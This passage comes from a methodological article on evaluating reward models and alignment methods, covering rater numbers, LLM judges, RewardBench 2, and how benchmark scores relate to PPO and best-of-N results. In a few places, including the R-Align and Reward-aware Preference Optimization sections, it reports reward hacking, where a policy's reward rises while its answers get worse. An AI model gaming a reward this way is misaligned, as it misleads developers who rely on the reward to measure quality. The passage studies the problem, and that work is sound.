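| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

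Pairwise accuracy is closer to matching the majority vote than to matching the full spread of opinion. One or two raters per item were best for matching the majority vote on four of the five datasets, while matching the full spread took at least 40. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work as a warning that the usual three to five raters are often too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also finds that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible at a fixed budget.

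The extreme numbers are a poor guide for a general benchmark, because 250 ratings at 240 raters per item cover only one item. One item is enough in the simulator because the same kind of noise affects the second model on every item, but real reward models fail on different items.

The simulator also assumes that ratings of different items are independent, although the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption and resampled real ratings. In the chatbot safety data, all 123 raters labeled all 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings from this dataset, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when whole raters were resampled and 0.019 when ratings were resampled separately for each item. For the toxic comments, which raters labeled in batches of 20, resampling whole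 raters increased the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

The best number of raters per item also changed. For accuracy on the chatbot safety data, it was 40 with resampled ratings and one with the simulator, so the ideal number for this kind of measure is still uncertain. It probably also depends on the task. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where people checked explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, one or two raters per input were best for most budgets, perhaps because such questions have clearer answers than questions about offensiveness.

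The total number of people matters as well as the number per item. Suppose one reward model's lead over another varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the variance of the lead on a single label is otherwise 0.10 from items and 0.10 from everything else. The error variance of the average lead is then

0.10 / items + 0.0009 / annotators + 0.10 / labels

With these invented values, 5,000 labels can give very different precision.

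| How the tester spends 5,000 labels | Standard error of the lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 annotator labels 5,000 items | 3.1 |
| The same 5 annotators label 1,000 items | 1.7 |
| 100 annotators share 1,000 items, with five labels each | 1.1 |
| 100 annotators share 5,000 items, with one label each | 0.7 |

Collecting one label per item is the best design when 100 people share the work and the worst when one person does all of it. But to find out which items people disagree on, a tester still needs repeated labels on a subset.

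### When judges replace annotators

Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert ratings are expensive and hard to collect in large numbers, while LLM judges are quick and cheap. Replacing people with a judge removes the variation between people from the data. That variation is still part of the uncertainty in any claim about what people prefer, and nobody can estimate it from the judge's labels.

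The judge also becomes a facet, usually with only one or two judges per test. The interaction between item and judge made up 43.9% of the variance in Messing's safety study, but a tester can't estimate it with only one judge, just as they can't estimate var(pt) with only one template. With two judges, the 95% interval for the variance between judges runs from a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it, even if the tester knows each judge's average exactly and the judge effects are normally distributed.

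Malik and colleagues used two judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the factuality items in RewardBench 2 and kept only the 475 on which both agreed. The published labels therefore don't show how much the choice of judge matters, and the factuality results apply only to questions on which these two models agree.

Agreement between judges helps screen out independent mistakes, but not mistakes the judges share. Suppose two judges each choose between two possible verdicts and are right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of items, and 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they both get the same 5% of items wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest, they agree on 91%, but 5.8% of the agreed labels are wrong. Higher agreement can therefore accompany worse labels. Malik and colleagues spot-checked examples by hand, which would catch some shared mistakes.

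Even a single judge may contradict its earlier verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had confirmed every label in this domain, but it scored only 73.3% there when Malik and colleagues tested it as a reward model. The task had changed from finding the most accurate answer to finding the best one or rating each answer separately. Ties between ratings may have lowered the score, but the result still suggests that the labels depend on the instruction as well as on the judge.

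Using the same judge to label training and test data could also favor some training methods. GPT-4o labeled the Tulu training data and helped label the test, and reward models trained on the Tulu data scored higher on factuality than those trained on the Skywork data. The Tulu data may teach more about factual accuracy, or the models may have learned GPT-4o's labeling habits. Having people or an unrelated judge relabel the test items would help separate these explanations.

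One remedy is to use more judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) finds that this improves the ranking when there are plenty of comparisons, but can make it worse when the total is small, because each judge contributes too little data. Judges trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so five of them can provide less information than five independent judges.

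Another approach is to test a judge against people before relying on it. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is designed for the common case where each annotator labels only a few items. In its simulations, the inferior model passed less than 5% of the time, and panels of three annotators made the best use of the labels. Tasks with two possible labels, like most preference pairs, needed more items. Passing is only as meaningful as the human labels used in the test. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that agreement with people who had no real preference is not evidence of good judgment.

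### Items with a checkable answer

Malik and colleagues try to avoid the problem by testing accuracy wherever they can, so that the benchmark doesn't present subjective preferences as correct. When testing safety, they left out contested categories such as subjective matters and underspecified requests.

This works for claims about correctness. If a reward model is meant to pick the right solution to an equation or the program that passes a set of tests, it doesn't matter whether annotators like the answer's style. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But correctness still has to be checked reliably. Differences in rounding and units made automatic grading unreliable on the mathematics items, so Malik and colleagues verified every item by hand.

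Leaving out contested items doesn't work for claims that a reward model reflects human preferences, because it removes the cases in which those preferences differ. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlate at 0.89 with human votes from Chatbot Arena and at least 0.95 with three other accuracy benchmarks, though the few very weak models probably raise all of these figures. A method that wins on checkable items may well produce more correct answers, but finding out whether people prefer its tone, length or way of refusing requires labels from many people.

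## Training experiments and claims about alignment methods

Developers compare reward models on benchmarks because training a policy model with every candidate would cost too much. A high score is useful only if it predicts what happens when they use the reward model. Scores often predict the results of best-of-N selection, but once a reward model is reasonably good, a higher score has so far predicted very little about the results of training with it.

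### Best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-N results for 113 reward models. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small model trained only on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Each reward model then picked one answer per prompt on seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. The average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Scores in the Math domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Scores in the Focus and Ties domains predicted results less well, probably because none of the seven tests needs the skills they measure.

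The 0.87 applies to a policy model with much room for improvement. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger policy models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that it mattered little which one a reward model picked. Results on the seven tests then stopped correlating with one another, so the researchers kept the weaker model. That choice makes sense for detecting differences between reward models, but the benchmark score will probably matter less to a developer with a strong policy model.

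The relationship is also less clear for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its ranking of reward models and their best-of-N results, and at most 0.09 for two older personalization benchmarks. All its rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests the comparison covered only six reward models. With six models, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

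### Training with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Their setup also penalized the policy model for drifting too far from where it started. The policy model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO training. A version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

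| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin and training prompts as the policy model | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but with very low scores | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on the Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differ by almost 19 points, but the resulting policy models differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy model came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest score in the group. Two reward models in this row have identical listed settings, yet their policy models differ by 0.8 points, so most of the 1.2-point range could be chance. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint for each reward model across several training settings, which may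 have hidden some differences.

The third row shows the sharpest loss. Different developers trained Llama 8B Instruct and the Tulu models from the same base model. With the same preference pairs, learning rate and number of passes through the data, a reward model built on Tulu scored 68.0 on the benchmark, and the policy model trained with it reached 60.4. Two reward models built on Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, at 72.6 and 72.1, but the policy models trained with them reached only 54.5 and 55.8, barely above the starting score. Yet the three Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at best-of-N selection.

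The correlation between the published scores and the PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 over all 17 models, 0.21 without the one model that scored 6.1, and −0.72 among the 14 models that scored at least 49.8. The last correlation is negative because the highest-scoring models had origins poorly suited to this policy model.

Malik and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in origin or training prompts between the reward model and the policy model. They also found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, which may be part of the reason. But they trained only a Tulu policy model. If the Llama-based reward models also failed with a Llama policy model, the problem would lie in those reward models rather than in the mismatch. Testing each kind of reward model with each kind of policy model would distinguish between the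 two explanations.

They advise developers to take the data and training settings of a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from the developer's own lineage. This means measuring the training method, which a leaderboard of finished reward models tests only indirectly, since most methods appear there with just one or two base models.

### The negative correlation of 2024

An earlier experiment had raised doubts about the first RewardBench. Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer in a pair and one picked at random became the rejected answer. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models.

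Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with less popular policy models. Four of the nine policy models scored slightly below the untrained Llama model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

This is weak evidence that the relationship is negative in general. Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range, which makes correlations unstable. The policy models also differed little. The best and worst were 44 Arena points apart, so voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time, and each score had a margin of error of about 10 points. The finding does show that the top of the 2024 leaderboard was a poor guide for this use.

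Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark. The correlation is based on nine reward models, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics before choosing the best predictors, so the correlation would probably be lower for a new set of reward models.

### Similar scores, different results

Later experiments with other policy models found the same kind of gap. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before judging answers and score about equally well on three reward model benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy model kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. Earning higher rewards without giving better answers is called reward hacking.

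In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model mostly made the policy model's answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer length stable and gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but they did not always lead to better ArenaHard results. The larger reward model's advantage was about 3 points on a mathematics test and at most 1 point on code.

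In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), selecting a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set would have led to the wrong choice. The judges check science answers against a list of criteria. Four of them are probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state rather than a written verdict. The fixed test measures agreement with GPT-4o on existing answers, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-4o also scored the trained policy models. The policy model scored 0.232 before training.

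| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policy model's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge on the fixed test produced the worst policy model. Xie and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that its rewards differed too little for the policy model to learn much. Their training method, GRPO, compares four answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, but in the eight groups they inspected, the largest probe gave all four answers nearly the same high reward. Accuracy doesn't measure this problem because it ignores the size of score gaps.

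The exact order in the table is less certain. Xie and colleagues trained one policy model per judge, with one seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and used 100 prompts in the final test. The 95% intervals for the best and worst policy models just touch, and they don't include variation between training runs. Xie and colleagues also fitted the probes used in training on a separate, smaller set of labels, so the fixed test didn't measure exactly the same probes.

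The choice of test for the policy model can also change which reward model looks better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports results for a Llama policy model trained with seven reward models. The policy model trained with InternLM2-7B scored higher than the one trained with InternLM2-20B on Arena-Hard (45.3 to 37.3) but lower on WildBench, another set of difficult user requests (19.9 to 30.7). The 7-billion-parameter version of the paper's own reward model, POLAR, came first on all seven tests of general ability and instruction following, and its lead on most of them was large enough to outweigh the effect of the choice of test.

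### Alignment methods on unfamiliar prompts

Comparisons of alignment methods similarly depend on the prompts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares five methods applied to the same LLaMA-7B model. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model. The other three methods don't need one. DPO learns from pairs of answers, KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training.

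The table shows how often each model, sampled at a low temperature, answered a harmful request that it should have refused. The training data included prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF but none from the other two datasets.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails (unfamiliar) | DataAdvisor (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
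| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

On familiar prompts, KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On the unfamiliar sets, KTO's error rate is 13 and 37 points higher than PPO's. The ranking of DPO and PPO also reverses on DataAdvisor. No model refused more than 2.2% of harmless prompts at this temperature, so PPO and DPO didn't get their low error rates by refusing everything.

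For ordinary requests, Janiak and colleagues measured how often a model's answer was at least as factual as a reference answer. That share was 12 to 17 points lower for every method on AlpacaEval, an unfamiliar set, than on AlpacaFarm, the familiar one. The unfamiliar harmful prompts, by contrast, affected each method differently, so the ranking changed there.

The error rate depends heavily on how the reward model is used. With the same reward model, it was 0.4% on DataAdvisor for PPO and 88.1% for best-of-16. Best-of-16 can only choose among answers the original model gives, and that model rarely refused these requests.

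The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety verdicts, so judging errors can't explain gaps this large. Unequal tuning might explain part of them, since Janiak and colleagues adjusted only one setting for PPO. The published error rates also don't show how much results vary between training runs. The table therefore compares only these particular training setups, and another learning rate might have helped KTO.

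### Equal tuning and repeated runs

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, designed a more controlled comparison. They used one reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, in place of human opinion, both to label the training pairs and to score the final answers, so the test measures exactly what the training was supposed to achieve. They chose settings on separate validation prompts and trained the 8-billion-parameter policy model three times with the best settings.

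In their first experiment, they trained the smaller model with DPO, using either prompts from real chatbot users (the LMSYS dataset) or synthetic prompts from a language model. Win rates compare each trained model with the same model before DPO.

| Training prompts | Win rate on new LMSYS prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 71.6% ± 2.0 |
| Synthetic | 67.3% ± 1.0 | 73.3% ± 1.1 |

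Training on real prompts worked better when the test prompts came from the same source, LMSYS, while training on synthetic prompts worked better on AlpacaEval. Chance could explain the difference in AlpacaEval win rates, but the average rewards show the same reversal and their intervals don't overlap. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on real prompts works better. This is true for the LMSYS prompts, but a claim about prompts in general would need more than two test sets.

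One result was fairly stable across the comparison of methods. KTO trailed both DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, by 5 to 14 points on both prompt sets and with both the 8- and the 70-billion-parameter policy model. DPO and SimPO were too close to separate with the smaller model. With the larger one, DPO beat SimPO by 2 and 5 points, but Sun and colleagues could run each method only once. All of these results come from one judge. Janiak and colleagues, using a different judge and criteria, rank KTO and DPO as the best methods for factual accuracy.

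The training method and the reward model interacted much more strongly. Online training draws new answers from the policy model as it learns, while offline training uses a fixed collection. With the true judge's scores, the online version of Sun and colleagues' own method won 78.6% of comparisons on LMSYS prompts, compared with 70.2% offline. When online training instead used a reward model learned from preference pairs, as most developers would have to, the win rate fell to 57.3%. In the larger policy model it fell from 85.7% to 52.9%. The learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores dropped. Whether online training beats offline training therefore depends on the reward model, and three careful runs with a single reward model would not have shown this.

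### What "method A is better" generalizes over

The sentence "method A produces better reward models than method B" leaves at least six facets unstated.

- **Training seed.** Two pairs of reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with identical listed settings differ by 0.5 and 1.1 points on RewardBench 2.
- **Base model.** The size of the Skywork training data's lead over the Tulu data depended on the base model.
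- **Template.** A new question around the same items can reverse the order of two reward models.
- **Domain.** The Skywork data won on Focus and lost on factuality.
- **Annotator.** Labels often come from only one or two judges.
- **Policy model.** A reward model that suits one policy model may fail with another. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators* trained policy models from both the Llama and Qwen families, which is the kind of design that can detect this.

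Error bars from repeated training cover only the variation between seeds. As an invented example that ignores interactions between sources of variation, suppose A leads B by 3 points, and the lead varies with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, 2 between base models, 3 between templates, 4 between domains and 2 between annotators. With one seed, base model, template, domain and annotator, the standard error is √(1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 4), or 5.8 points. Using five seeds instead of one still gives 5.8. With three seeds, three base models, ten templates, six domains and five annotators, it falls to 2.5, so even this much larger study would leave some doubt about a 3-point lead.

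Each common design supports a narrower claim than the general one.

| Design | Claim it supports | What could still reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model per method, one benchmark | This reward model beats that one on items built in the same way | Another seed, or any facet below |
| Several seeds, one base model | A beats B on average with this base model and benchmark | Another base model |
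| Several base models, one template | A tends to beat B in this template with base models like these | Another template |
| Many templates with the same items | A beats B on average over wordings produced in the same way | Another domain |
| Several domains, treated as fixed | A has the higher average over these domains | A domain outside the list |
| Labels from one judge | A's reward models agree more with this judge | Other judges, or people |
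| Best-of-N with one policy model | A's reward models pick better answers from this policy model | A stronger policy model, or use in training |
| Training one policy model once per method | A's reward model gave the better result in this setup | Another run, policy model or final test |
| Several levels of every facet, crossed | A beats B on average over conditions like these | Conditions unlike the tested ones |

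Few developers can afford the design in the last row of the table for training experiments, but some studies carry out part of it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies how to choose training pairs for an online form of DPO, using a grid of models, datasets, judges and seeds, and reports the variance between runs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests how DPO, KTO, ORPO and other methods perform when one facet, the domain, changes. Benchmark scoring takes far less compute than training, so a study could use it to cover many templates and domains and save the training runs for varying seeds, base models and policy models.

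### What a few templates can prove

Many useful claims aren't about averages, and a templated test can settle some of them. If someone claims that a reward model judges mathematics by its content, one fair counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Wu and colleagues provided one by swapping the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics items, and it holds regardless of how many real prompts ask for a boxed answer. Similarly, the two judges in *R-Align* are a counterexample to the claim that equal benchmark scores guarantee equal training results, although two judges can't show how often equal scores come with unequal results.

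Testing with one template can also show that an effect exists. If method A reliably beats method B over several seeds in that template, A is better under at least one condition, and researchers can look for the cause. Simonsohn's argument for using a few well-chosen stimuli is based on this kind of question, about whether an effect exists.

Failures in a single template matter more when the reward model will train a policy model, because training can steer the policy model toward those failures even if they are rare in ordinary answers. Frick and colleagues found some support for this. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest prompt categories predicted the Arena results better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, though they again tested only nine reward models.

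This defense holds only if the test item is valid, and the yes-or-no question in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's utilitarianism test arguably was not. A failure also shows a problem only with the reward model that produced it. To attribute the failure to the training method, a researcher has to find it in several reward models trained that way, and less often in those trained another way.

Finding no counterexample also doesn't prove that a reward model generalizes. A model that passes in 20 templates drawn at random could still fail in up to 14% of the templates in that population, at 95% confidence. A researcher who tries 200 templates and publishes the worst has proved that a failure exists, but readers can't tell from that template how common or how large such failures are. Estimating their average size requires a sample of templates that nobody picked for their results, such as the twenty that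 could confirm a 4-point lead when five could not.
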